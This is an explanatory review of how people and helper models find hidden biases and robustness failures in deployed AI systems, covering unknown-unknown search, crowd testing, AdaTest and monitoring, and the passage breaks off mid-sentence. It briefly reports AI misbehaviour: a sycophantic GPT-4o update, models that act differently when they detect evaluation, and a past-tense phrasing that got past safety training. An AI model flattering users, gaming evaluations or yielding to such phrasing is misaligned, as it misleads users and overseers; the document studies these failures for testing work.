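# How people and AI find unknown biases and robustness failures in deployed systems, and decide when to retrain

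## What is being looked for, and why tests before release miss it

Failure discovery in deployed AI systems is the search for errors that a system makes in real use and that its developers did not think to test for. These include errors that affect one group of people and errors that appear when the system's surroundings change. People search for them, increasingly with help from AI models, and the findings must lead to a decision to retrain the system, fix it in a cheaper way, restrict its use or withdraw it.

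Suppose a hospital group buys a speech recogniser that turns nurses' spoken notes into text. In the developer's tests, its word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken) was 5%. Most nurses get about the same rate on the wards, and so do nurses with one particular accent when they dictate in a quiet office. But when those nurses dictate at a busy bedside, with alarms and other voices behind them, their rate is 30%, while colleagues with other accents stay near 5% in the same room. The software assigns high confidence to its wrong words, so no warning appears on the screen.

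The recogniser here is the target model, the deployed model whose failures people are looking for. The noisy recordings from nurses with that accent are a failure group, a set of inputs that share a describable feature and on which the model fails much more often than usual. An error that the model makes with high confidence is an unknown unknown, because the model's uncertainty doesn't reveal it. People also use the term for whole kinds of failure that nobody had listed.

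The hospital's transcription system has a robustness failure because its performance drops in ordinary ward noise, which it ought to withstand. It also has a bias, because some people get systematically worse results and nothing in the task of transcribing notes justifies the difference. If noise spoiled everyone's notes equally, the system would have a robustness failure but no bias. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a US expert committee, uses "bias" more loosely to include any over-generalisation beyond the training data, such as when a system that learned one adversary's tactics faces a different adversary. Under that definition, nearly every robustness failure is a bias, and the term no longer distinguishes failures that leave some people worse off than others.

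Nobody at the hospital has time to listen to every recording, so the people in charge use other models to help. A helper model proposes tests, retrieves cases or sorts errors. For example, it might group the nurses' typed corrections and show that many come from the same wards. An AI judge checks the target model's outputs for errors, such as a dose in a transcript that makes no sense given the rest of the note. The people and these models form a human-AI team. To repair the recogniser by training, the team will probably use finetuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. To check whether that worked, the team needs held-out data, which is a set of labelled recordings that it kept out of the training and uses only for checking.

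### Why the average barely moves

Suppose the failure group makes up 2% of all recordings. If its error rate rises from 5% to 30% while the rate for all other recordings stays at 5%, the overall rate becomes 0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 30% = 5.5%. A manager looking at a chart of weekly averages could easily mistake that half-point rise for chance variation. If an update at the same time lowers the error rate for the other 98% from 5% to about 4.5%, the overall rate stays at about 5%.

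Splitting the average by accent only partly reveals the problem. Suppose that one recording in ten comes from a nurse with the accent, one in five comes from a noisy room, and the two are unrelated, which gives the 2% of recordings with both. The error rate is then 10% across all recordings with the accent and 7.5% across all those from noisy rooms. Both figures deserve a look, but they are far below the 30% for recordings with both, and someone still has to think of checking accent and noise together. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026), a critique of AI evaluation, calls the general problem distributional concealment and includes novice users, unfamiliar settings and minority populations among the things an average can hide.

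Real speech recognisers have large gaps of this sort. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of accented English, comparing a standard accent in each dataset with the accent that had the highest average error. Averaged over the systems, the gap ranged from 9 percentage points (Irish English against standard southern British) to 26 (Vietnamese English against mainstream US English). These figures are for the worst-served accents, so they do not describe a typical speaker with an accent. The gap narrowed over time to a statistically significant degree in only two of the eight datasets, and in one of those two it widened again with the latest releases.

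### Why release tests miss it

A release test is mostly a fixed set of inputs that somebody chose, with known answers. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 evaluations in developers' own technical reports, of which 12 took any account of accent diversity. Even a dataset that includes the right speakers may not reveal a failure if the results are averaged. The developers of MMS, a multilingual speech recogniser from Meta, reported results on the whole of Common Voice, a collection of recordings in many languages. Minority accents are a small part of its English recordings and a smaller part of the whole, so the average cannot show how well MMS recognises them.

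A fixed test can also measure the wrong thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, describes multiple-choice tests on which models reach correct answers through shortcuts. It also cites an experiment in which researchers finetuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The finetuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored similarly on benchmarks to more reliable models.

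User studies before release can also miss failures because few people take part. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) interviewed 35 people who work on machine-learning products and surveyed 267. A researcher on a chatbot team told them that user studies there had eight or ten participants at a time, and that even a deliberately diverse group of that size could not represent everybody. If ten participants are drawn at random, the chance of including at least one person from a group that makes up 2% of the population is about 18%.

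In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them, even when they held dangerous beliefs. More testers would not have been enough to prevent this. In its account of the episode, OpenAI wrote that its offline evaluations "generally looked good" and that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, so they had no measurement to support their concern.

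Conditions also change after the test. Users find new purposes for a system, its inputs shift, or a supplier alters a component. Such change over time is called drift, and nobody can write tests for all of it in advance. Even a small change can cause a failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how researchers got past a model's safety training by putting harmful requests into the past tense. Some models also detect that they are being evaluated, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, and may therefore behave differently in use.

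Developers can make release tests more like real use by replaying past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which developers take the openings of past conversations, with identifying details removed, let the new model write the next reply, and audit the replies. They don't have to imagine each failure beforehand, and they can state an expected rate of misbehaviour and later compare it with what users meet. Models that use tools remain the hardest case, because a faithful replay may have to reconstruct outside files or services as they were at the time. The conversations also come from people who used an earlier model, so they mostly leave out anyone who gave up on it or has not started yet.

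### Monitoring, complaints and search

Most teams that monitor a deployed system track metrics they chose in advance. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 practitioners, 77% of whom said they monitor their systems in production. They usually set a threshold on a statistical measure and get an alert when the measure crosses it. Respondents monitored fairness far less often than performance, drift or response time. The sample is small, and 35% of respondents lived in Pakistan, so the percentages are a rough guide. A threshold alert would catch the hospital's problem only if someone had already set up a separate metric for that accent in noisy rooms and had the corrected transcripts needed to calculate it.

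Other teams wait for complaints. "You'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online," an engineer told Holstein and colleagues, and 51% of their survey respondents rated it at least "very" accurate that teams often discover serious issues only after deployment. Complaints do reveal failures that nobody had listed. Users' posts exposed the fault in the GPT-4o update, and OpenAI withdrew it after about a week. But Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that this case was easy because the fault seemed to affect all users and made for funny or alarming posts. News of a failure that affects only a small share of users may never spread that way. A nurse whose dictated notes come out garbled, for example, might blame the microphone and retype the line without reporting the problem.

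The remaining option is active search, which means looking for failures without a list to check against and before anyone complains. Monitoring can catch failures before a complaint, but only the kinds that someone has already named. Complaints can reveal a new kind, but only after the system has failed a person who noticed and reported it. In 2022 the National Academies committee judged that existing techniques could explain biases only after they had emerged, and it called for methods to discover and measure bias in human-AI teams. Practitioners also seem to feel this need. In a survey by Holstein and colleagues, 80% of respondents whose teams had found no fairness issues suspected that they might have missed some.

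A complaint is often a good place to start a search for failures. When a search finds one, the team should start tracking a metric for it.

Rao and colleagues define post-deployment monitoring as any type of measurement, continuous or not, of an AI system that is in at least partial working operation, which covers everything described above. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published their report, AI 800-4, in March 2026. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025, and sorts monitoring into six categories. The last column of the table below applies these categories to the invented hospital.

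| Category | Guiding question | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Word error rate, by ward and by group of speakers |
| Operational | Is service consistent across the infrastructure? | Delays and outages |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Whether nurses notice wrong words |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Tampering with recordings |
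| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Law on patient records |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether some staff or patients end up worse off across many hospitals |

None of the six specifically covers failures that nobody has listed. The accent failure would fall partly under functionality and partly under large-scale impacts. On large-scale impacts, a workshop participant asked how to see whether adverse events disproportionately affect certain groups.

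Rao and colleagues call best practices and validated methods in this field "nascent". Some of the obstacles they record are mundane. The correct answers needed to check outputs arrive late, are expensive or do not exist. Drift is hard to detect. People ignore pop-up surveys, or only the unhappy ones answer. Their evidence is expert opinion, so it shows what practitioners find difficult, not how often systems fail or how well any one method works.

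### The cycle in five steps

The work runs in a cycle, from a search to a repaired and retested system and back to a search.

1. Search. The team collects cases in which the target model may have failed. A helper model can write new tests, an AI judge can read real outputs, and people can go through users' corrections. At this point they have a pile of errors and no explanation.

2. Name the pattern. Someone has to describe what the errors share, in words that would let another person pick out new cases. "Nurses with this accent, in rooms with alarms" does that. "Cluster 14" does not.

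3. Confirm it. The team gathers fresh recordings that fit the description, and others that differ from them in one respect, and measures both. Apparent group differences are easy to produce by accident. In the speech data that *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) examines, error rates differed between age groups of middle-aged adults, for which there is no sensible cause; poor balance between the groups is the likelier explanation. Other groups had too few speakers to support a conclusion. (Five hundred recordings from three nurses are evidence about three nurses.) That study also leaves out recordings with a signal-to-noise ratio below 10 decibels, a reasonable rule when accent alone is in question. At the hospital the same rule could delete the very failure the team is trying to confirm, so it should compare accents at equal levels of noise instead.

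4. Choose a response. Finetuning on noisy-ward recordings is one option. The hospital could also hand out headset microphones, send bedside notes to a typist, stop bedside dictation or drop the product. Among the survey respondents of Holstein and colleagues whose teams had tried to fix a fairness issue, 73% had tried collecting more training data, the commonest strategy.

5. Test again. The team checks the changed system on held-out data from the failure group, and then on everyone else's recordings, to find regressions: cases the old model handled correctly and the updated model gets wrong. Newer is not reliably better. For speakers of English with a Nkore accent (Nkore is a language of Uganda), Metzger and colleagues found that the word error rate of MMS on one set of sentences was 65 points higher than that of the system before it in their series. Different developers built the two, so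 the figure shows what a customer who switched would have met, and not the effect of one team's update. Either way, only a test with those speakers in it would have caught the difference. The noisy-ward recordings therefore belong in the release test for the next version, and the team has to repeat the check as staff, wards and software change.

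## Errors a model makes with high confidence

Researchers developed the first active search methods for classifiers, models that sort each input into one of a few classes. A classifier usually returns a confidence score between 0 and 1 along with its label, and the obvious approach is to have people check the predictions with low scores. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* gives the example of a photo classifier, in which a person checks whether a photo shows a cat only when the model's confidence is low. The early work on unknown unknowns looked for errors among the high-confidence predictions that nobody checked.

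### What counts as an unknown unknown

Vandenhof and Law (2019), in *Contradict the Machine*, call an input an unknown unknown if the model gives it a wrong label with confidence above a threshold that the searchers choose. If the model's confidence in the wrong label is lower, the input is a known unknown, since the low confidence gives some warning. Most studies also restrict the search to one critical class, the label that does the most harm when it is wrong, such as "harmless" in a filter that keeps advertisements off pages with hate speech.

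The usual confidence threshold in these studies is 0.65, which is not very high. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, objected that a well-calibrated model, one whose scores match how often it is right, should be wrong on 35% of the inputs it scores at 0.65, so finding those errors shows only that the scores are accurate. They proposed looking for overconfidence instead, by dividing the number of errors found by the number the scores predict. The predicted number is the sum of (1 − s) over the inputs checked, where s is the model's confidence score for each input. A team that checks 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.9 should expect 10 errors, so if it finds 30, the ratio is 3. A ratio near 1 means that the team found about as many errors as the scores predicted.

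Many unknown unknowns come from gaps in the training data. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a classifier whose training photos show only black dogs and only white or brown cats. Suppose there are 500 of each animal. The rule "black means dog" is right on all 1,000 photos, while a rule based on noses and whiskers is right on perhaps 970, because some animals face away from the camera. Training favours the rule with fewer errors, so the classifier relies on colour. A test set from the same collection has no white dogs either, so testing doesn't reveal the problem. When a user later submits a white dog, the classifier answers "cat" with a high score, because every white animal in its training photos was a cat.

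White dogs may be quite common among the users' photos. They are outliers only in comparison with the training data, which a customer who buys a classifier rarely has. Unlike errors caused by random noise, the errors on white dogs have a feature in common, so a person who finds one mislabelled white dog knows where to look for more.

Active learning, a standard way to choose which inputs people should label, usually picks those the model is least certain about, so a white dog misclassified with a score of 0.97 goes near the end of the queue. Random sampling finds such errors, but slowly. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) includes a calculation for a hate-speech filter that mislabels 5% of the pages in each class. If one page in a thousand contains hate speech, people must read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that the filter passed as harmless (20,000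 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 1). Those 20,000 pages would also include about 1,000 harmless ones that it flagged.

### Searching by region

Lakkaraju and colleagues gave the first algorithm for this search. It treats the target model as a black box and needs only its labels and scores. The searchers start with all the inputs to which the model has confidently given the critical class c. They also have an oracle, meaning a person or group who can supply the true label, and a budget of B labels. Checking an input x at step t has the utility

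u(x_t) = 1[o(x_t) ≠ c] − γ · cost(x_t)

where o(x_t) is the oracle's label and the bracket equals 1 if that label differs from c and 0 if it doesn't. The cost of a label lies between 0 and 1, and so does γ, which sets how much the cost matters. In the experiment with photos every label cost 1 and γ was 0.2, so an error was worth 0.8 and a wasted check −0.2. The aim is the largest total over B checks.

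First, the algorithm divides the confident predictions into regions with short descriptions. Each description combines conditions on features, such as a review containing one word and lacking another. A standard pattern-mining program generates the candidates. A good region contains inputs that resemble one another, have similar confidence scores and differ from inputs in other regions. Finding the best set of regions is computationally intractable, so the algorithm repeatedly picks the candidate that covers the most new inputs relative to its penalty for falling short of these criteria, until every input belongs to a region.

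The second step is a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide a limited number of coins between trying new machines and playing the best one so far. Here each region is a machine, and a coin is one human label for a random input from that region. After sampling every region once, the algorithm always picks the region with the highest score, which is the average utility there so far plus a bonus that is larger for regions it has sampled less. Nobody needs to label an input twice, so a good region runs out of errors as the search finds them, and the algorithm therefore gives older results less weight. If a region had 80 unchecked inputs when an error turned up and has 40 now, that result has half its original weight.

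In the photo data, three of the regions contained white chihuahuas, white cats and brown dogs, respectively. The algorithm selected relatively few photos of white cats for labeling, which the training data had covered. It selected many photos of chihuahuas until none were left.

The method assumes that the errors are concentrated in certain parts of the data and that the available features can describe those parts. If either assumption fails, no algorithm of this kind can beat blind search.

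Lakkaraju and colleagues tested their method on four datasets, with a confidence threshold of 0.65 and a budget for checking 20% of the predictions above it. Two datasets each contained 10,000 sentences about films, and they removed some groups of examples from the training data. For the third, they trained a model on Amazon reviews of electronics and tested it on reviews of books. The fourth contained 25,000 photos of cats and dogs, and in the training half all the dogs were black and none of the cats were. They measured regret, which is how much less utility a method collects than it would by making the best possible choice at every step. Their method had the lowest regret on all four datasets, beating random choice and a strategy of checking the least confident predictions above the threshold. It also beat two strategies that chose the inputs least similar to the training data, even though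 those two had access to that data.

These results come from favourable conditions. In three of the four datasets, the researchers had created the gap by removing whole groups of examples, so the errors were likely to be concentrated. The labelling limit was also large, at 20% of the confident predictions. For a system that makes a million such predictions, that would be 200,000 human labels.

The utility formula has a weakness too, because the tenth white chihuahua earns as much as the first brown dog. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, rebuilt the photo experiment with black cats missing from the training data. Most of the first five errors that the best bandit policy returned were near-identical tabby cats beside a cage. They proposed a different total:

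U = Σ_x s_x · max_{q ∈ S} sim(x, q)

S is the set of errors found so far, and sim measures how alike two inputs are. Each confident prediction x adds to the total according to its similarity to the nearest known error, so finding a second tabby by the cage adds almost nothing. Their algorithm beat the bandit by 24% to 46% on this measure, though the bandit was not built to maximise it.

Maurer and Bennette then repeated the comparison on the same datasets. Checking the least confident predictions above 0.65 scored higher on coverage than the algorithm designed for coverage, the reverse of what Bansal and Weld had found. Maurer and Bennette argue that the coverage formula rewards errors that lie near confident predictions, even if the errors themselves barely pass the threshold, and that such errors are easy to find in bulk. Their own method, which gives more credit for errors made with higher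 confidence, found the most overconfidence per label on the photos, with a median ratio 1.6 times the bandit's. On the two sets of film sentences, where the overconfidence lay just above the threshold, all the methods did about equally well. A team therefore has to decide which errors it most wants to find before it can say which search method is best.

### Paying people to find the errors

An algorithm that picks examples from a fixed collection can't find failures outside it. Attenberg and colleagues instead paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to find and submit web pages that a classifier would get wrong. Trusted judges then decided what each page contained. Workers earned a token sum for submitting pages and up to 50 cents for each confirmed error.

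The first design failed, partly because workers waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded. The researchers then immediately showed workers how the classifier labeled each page. Workers responded by submitting harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, which were easy to find but not what the researchers wanted. Some cheated by sending random pages and claiming that the classifier was wrong. So the researchers set up a separate task for finding offensive pages that the classifier labeled harmless, and based the bonus on the classifier's confidence. An error at nearly 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents, and one at 75% earned less.

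For comparison, student interns checked a random sample of pages spread evenly over the range of confidence scores. They found errors in 9% of pages for a hate-speech classifier and 16% for an adult-content classifier. Among the pages that paid workers submitted, they were wrong on 27% and just over 25%. In a quarter of the errors the workers found, the classifier had been 100% confident that an offensive page was harmless, while most of the errors the students found were near misses. Because the workers chose which pages to submit, the percentages for their pages show how productive the search was, not how often the classifiers failed in use.

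Attenberg and colleagues also checked whether the workers had just collected unrelated oddities. They trained a new model only on the errors the workers had found, to tell missed offensive pages from wrongly flagged harmless ones. It did well on worker-found errors it had not seen, which is good evidence that these errors had features in common. The same model did poorly on the errors the students had found, so the two searches had found different kinds of failure. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes how the organisers of the CATS4ML challenge later applied the idea to photos, rewarding participants for finding images that classifiers mislabelled.

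Vandenhof and Law combined paid workers with a bandit algorithm. Their system first learns simple rules that approximate when the target model confidently predicts the critical class, such as "a review that contains 'best' and lacks 'bad' is positive". It then shows a worker a review that fits the rule. If the review is negative, the worker has found an unknown unknown and reports it. If it is positive, the worker tries to rewrite it to be negative while still fitting the rule, for example as "The best part of this film was the end credits". A worker who can't do this rejects the task. The bandit algorithm chooses which rule to show next.

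They tested this on film reviews, food reviews and text messages, again after removing part of the training data. Total utility was higher than with the method of Lakkaraju and colleagues, by 67.5% on film reviews, 32.1% on food reviews and 68.5% on text messages. Choosing the rules at random worked about as well as choosing them with the bandit. The rules helped a great deal on two datasets but not on the film reviews, where their precision was only 60.7%. The collection and the workers' rewriting each supplied a substantial share of the errors.

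Rewriting a photo is much harder than rewriting a sentence. In *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* (2021), Han, Dong and Demartini had people describe photos instead, and compared the descriptions with the model's representation of the photos. They trained a classifier on 1,000 photos of birds, zebras and trains, then tested it on photos that also included aeroplanes, giraffes and clocks. For each photo the model classifies with high confidence, the method lists the photos most similar to it in the model's representation and those most similar according to the descriptions. If the two lists hardly overlap, the prediction is suspect. Each round adds the 100 most suspect photos to the training set, with labels taken from the descriptions, and retrains the model.

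Accuracy rose from 0.46 to 0.83 by the fifth round when the researchers added only photos from the three missing classes. In practice, nobody would know which classes were missing, and without that knowledge accuracy took ten rounds to reach 0.82. The model's confidence in its remaining errors on the missing classes also fell within the first few rounds, so an ordinary check of uncertain predictions could start to catch them. The researchers simulated the crowd, using five existing captions per photo in place of new crowd work. The first round of the search did little better than picking at random, since 55 of the 100 photos it picked came from the missing classes, which made up about half of the test photos.

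### When the assumptions fail

All of these methods assume that whoever supplies the true label is right. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest collecting several labels per input when the labellers are unreliable, which works if their mistakes are independent. In that case, three labellers who are each wrong 10% of the time will produce a wrong majority only 2.8% of the time. But if all three share the model's misunderstanding, the majority label will match the model's wrong prediction, and the search will record it as correct.

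Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, give an example of how that could happen. A contract requires a distributor to report unauthorised use of the "Trademarks", and a definition elsewhere limits the word to the names in one exhibit. GPT-5.6-terra, which saw only the reporting clause, gave the wrong answer on whether a similar name outside the exhibit must be reported. A human labeller who saw only that clause could easily do the same. Another language model is a risky labeller too. On questions about invented vocabularies, DeepSeek V4 Flash also got 78% of GPT-6-astra's errors wrong, against 29% if their errors had been independent. (The two may have chosen different wrong answers, so a comparison would still expose some of these.)

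The remedy is to give the labeller information that the target model lacked. DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 70% to 97% when Wu and Xiao gave it the source's definition, but only to 71% when it used an explanation it had written from its own knowledge. In real contracts, even the source's definition fixed only about half of the errors.

Sometimes people don't know the right label either. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) compares language models with a human consensus on 100 cases. The models disagreed with the consensus on 3.8% to 10.1% of the cases where the annotators were confident, and on 23.8% to 47.6% of those where they were not. The second group has only 21 cases, so the figures are rough. Still, a search that focuses on where apparent errors are most common may favor the cases with the least reliable labels.

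The features can also fail to capture what causes the errors. Suppose the hospital with the faulty speech recogniser stores each recording's ward, length and time of day, but not its background noise or the speaker's accent. The failures could then be spread thinly over all the regions, and the bandit would do no better than chance. Han and colleagues raise a related objection to region search, that varied errors may be scattered outside the regions it selects. A team that finds nothing can't tell whether the model is sound or the features are useless, so it makes sense to keep part of the budget for random checks.

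A language model that writes free text has no single confidence score to compare with τ, so researchers use substitutes such as the model's stated confidence, the hedges in its wording or the agreement among its repeated answers. They often judge a substitute by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks less certain than a randomly chosen correct one. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge, and hedging had an AUROC of 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

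Asking a model the same question again helps only a little. DeepSeek V4 Flash at first got 229 of Wu and Xiao's questions wrong, and a majority vote over ten more answers was still wrong on 142 of them. On questions about familiar words that the source had redefined, agreement among the answers distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.56, and the model's stated confidence did so with an AUROC of 0.46, where 0.5 is chance.

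Letting a model decline to answer removes many confident errors but leaves more questions unanswered. Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1-mini 532 yes-or-no questions. When the model had to answer, it was wrong with a stated confidence of at least 0.8 on 21.1% of them. When it could abstain, that share fell to 2.8%, but it answered only 42.7% of the questions.

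A model's confidence can sometimes help identify its errors. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) computed confidence from the probabilities a model assigns to its answer tokens. This gave an average AUROC of 0.806 for a small model, Qwen3-4B, which rose to 0.879 after supervised finetuning. Reinforcement learning made the scores less reliable. In Wu and Xiao's results, Jev, a model that reports its own confidence, ranked its errors on the contracts with an AUROC of 0.636 without the definition and 0.868 with an explanation drawn from the source. The explanation also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that confidence is a poor guide to errors when a model lacks a fact it needs and nothing in the input shows that the fact is missing, as in the white dog example.

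### Searching without a confidence score

Since 2025, researchers have continued to focus limited testing budgets where errors turn up, but several have dropped the confidence threshold and count any error. They also use helper models to write or retrieve the test cases. *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (Xu, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) still uses a bandit, with about 3,000 topics as its arms. At each step, a helper model finds a text on the chosen topic, translation systems translate it and an AI judge scores the results. The bandit came close to finding the hardest topics with 6% of the resources needed to test everything. The hardest topic for translation was the difference between prison and jail, which few people would have guessed.

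The judge in that experiment was a Gemini model, and so was one of the translation systems, so shared mistakes are a concern here too. Xu and colleagues checked the texts the search found with an independently trained quality metric, and by that metric too, the texts got harder as the search went on.

*Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that searches Wikipedia for facts a model gets wrong. The method starts with 40 random paragraphs, and a helper model writes questions about each. When the target model fails more than half of the questions about a paragraph, the method tests similar paragraphs next. It drops starting points that lead to few further errors. Across eight language models, the average error rate on the resulting questions was 38%, compared with 30% for AutoBencher, an earlier automatic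 method. Five students checked 1,000 of the questions against the source paragraphs and found every answer correct.

The two studies reached different conclusions about whether one failure helps to predict the next. Song and colleagues found more errors by searching near known ones. Xu and colleagues estimated a topic's difficulty from its neighbours but gained nothing over a simpler bandit that ignored them. The results differ possibly because the studies measured similarity differently. Song and colleagues compared the meaning of whole paragraphs, while Xu and colleagues compared topics by shared keywords. If so, whether errors are concentrated, as Lakkaraju and colleagues assumed, depends partly on the measure of similarity.

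## People and language models writing tests together

Vandenhof and Law's workers rewrote film reviews one at a time, so every new failing example took some human thought. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes AdaTest, a tool for testing natural language processing (NLP) models, which handle human language. In AdaTest, a language model writes hundreds of test cases, and a person decides which of them are fair and where to look next.

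### What counts as a test

Each test in AdaTest has an input, which is one text or a pair of texts, and an expectation about what the target model should return. The searches for unknown unknowns needed a correct label for every input they checked. An expectation can be less specific than a correct label, so people can test a system even when nobody can write down a single right answer.

The simplest expectation requires or forbids a particular output. A sentiment classifier, which sorts text into positive, neutral and negative, should return "positive" for "This is so great!!". For "It's not bad", it may return anything except "negative".

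An expectation can also require that a harmless edit leaves the output unchanged. For instance, the classifier should give "good" and "good." the same label. At the hospital with the faulty speech recogniser, a tester could mix faint ward noise into a clear recording and require the same transcript, without knowing what the nurse said. Such a test only catches inconsistency, so a recogniser that gets both versions wrong in the same way passes.

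Translations and other free text can be right in many ways, so a test's expectation for them is a property that the output must have or lack. For example, a Portuguese translation of "The cake's icing" must not contain "cereja", which means cherry. A commercial translation system made this mistake with a similar sentence. Another model can check the property. When a text generator continues "Immigrants are", for example, the test fails if a toxicity classifier flags the continuation.

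Each test gets a failure score when it runs. The score can be a simple pass or fail, but a graded score is more useful because the program can use it to find passing tests that came close to failing. One such score is the probability that the classifier gives to the forbidden label.

### The testing loop

Ribeiro and Lundberg demonstrated the loop on a commercial sentiment classifier from Microsoft. They started with a topic called "Sensitive", a set of neutral statements about identity such as "I am a black woman" and "My friend is a Christian pastor". The classifier correctly rated none of these as negative.

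The program puts several tests from the topic, seven by default, into a prompt as a plain list. The helper model, GPT-3 in these experiments, then generates the next item on the list. The program repeats this until it has between 25 and 150 candidates, runs them all through the target model, sorts them by failure score and shows the person the top few.

The first round produced "I am a racial minority", which the classifier rated as negative. It also produced "I am tired of being silenced", which the classifier correctly rated as negative, so the person discarded that test. The person kept the valid failures and sorted them into two new topics, "Racial" and "Immigration". The immigration tests were only borderline failures, so the person opened that topic next. This put those tests in GPT-3's next prompt, and its suggestions moved towards clearer failures.

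After a few rounds, the classifier had also given confident negative ratings to "I am a cancer survivor", "I am hard of hearing" and "I opened a homeless shelter once." These errors are unknown unknowns and also evidence of bias. A company using the classifier to read customer comments would count some people as complaining when they had only described themselves.

In the user study, a participant checking whether the classifier handled negation moved from passing to failing tests by accepting four suggestions in turn. The classifier correctly gave "This is not good" a probability of 0 of being positive. The probability rose to 0.28 for "I didn't think the pizza was any good", 0.6 for "I didn't think the Thai escargot was good", and 0.94, a confident error, for "I didn't think the eggs were very good". The participant did not have to guess in advance which phrasing would cause the failure.

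To make the climb towards higher failure scores likely, the program favours high-scoring tests when it builds the prompt and puts the highest last, because GPT-3 gives more weight to the end of a list. This alone would soon fill the prompt with variations on one sentence, so the program also adds random noise to the scores, skips each test with a probability of 25% and penalises tests that resemble those already in the prompt.

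This worked as long as a reasonable share of GPT-3's top suggestions were valid, because the person rejected the others. A team can then finetune the target model on the failures and run the loop again, or start testing another model with the saved tests.

### Failures per minute

Ribeiro and Lundberg ran two user studies. In one, ten people with a background in machine learning and language processing tested the sentiment classifier and GPT-2, which was used to suggest the next words of a sentence. They worked for eight minutes at a time, starting from four tests that the model being tested passed. For comparison, they also used CheckList, an earlier method in which the tester writes sentence templates and a program fills them in to make many tests.

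In the other study, 24 people in the US with no technical background tested Perspective API, a toxicity classifier for content moderation. Half called themselves progressive and half conservative. They looked for political statements that they would consider appropriate to post but that the classifier labelled toxic. Their comparison tool, which updated the classifier's prediction at every keystroke, resembled Dynabench, a platform where people type examples to fool a model.

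Microsoft's *Partnering people with large language models to find and fix bugs* gives the average number of failures found per minute:

| Testers and topic | AdaTest | Comparison tool |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, clearly positive statements | 2 | 0.3 |
| Experts, negated positive statements | 1 | 0.2 |
| Experts, stereotypes about Muslims | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Experts, stereotypes about African Americans | 1.1 | 0.2 |
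| Non-experts, political statements | 1.5 | 0.15 |

The experts thus found about five times as many failures with AdaTest, and the non-experts about ten times as many. In earlier CheckList tests on the two sentiment topics, the same classifier had error rates of only 4% and 0%. Fixed templates had apparently missed the phrasings it got wrong. For example, it rated "I really liked this place" as positive but "I really like this place" as neutral.

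The tenfold figure overstates AdaTest's advantage, because the non-experts always used the Dynabench-like tool first and so had already practised on the classifier when they moved to AdaTest. Ribeiro and Lundberg put a loose upper limit of a factor of 2.5 on the effect of practice, which would still leave AdaTest about four times as productive.

Each non-expert also wrote statements while playing someone from the opposite political side. Six other participants then judged whether they could see themselves posting the statements written for their own side. They accepted about twice as many when the writer really belonged to that side. AdaTest made people faster, but it didn't give them knowledge of a group they didn't belong to. If the hospital's engineers wrote the tests for nurses' dictation, they could easily produce many failures on sentences that no nurse would say.

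Ribeiro and Lundberg removed invalid tests and near-duplicates before counting failures, but they weighted all the remaining failures equally, so a misread remark about Thai escargot added as much as one about cancer. The tests also may not resemble real use, because the program proposes them and ranks them by how badly they fail. The share that fail is therefore not an error rate in use, and the same is true of the web pages that Attenberg and colleagues' paid workers submitted. To estimate harm, a team would have to know how often people submit such inputs and what happens to those people when the model gets one wrong.

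The case studies are better evidence that AdaTest finds failures that matter to a working team. One team had a model that matched text to videos, which had already been through several external reviews by people trying to break it. One short session with AdaTest revealed a gender bias the team hadn't known about. Another team, which was building a model to detect tasks in emails and meeting notes, had already used CheckList and had generated training data with GPT-3. Two of its members spent an hour with AdaTest and found failures on sentences such as "While we wait for the manufacturer, let's build a slide deck", as well as errors they thought they had fixed.

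### Searching five billion images

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduced AdaVision. GPT-3 could not produce images, so where AdaTest would write new text, AdaVision retrieves existing images from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images with captions. Ribeiro and Lundberg also worked on AdaVision.

The aim is to find what the researchers call a bug, a topic t on which the target model fails far more often than usual:

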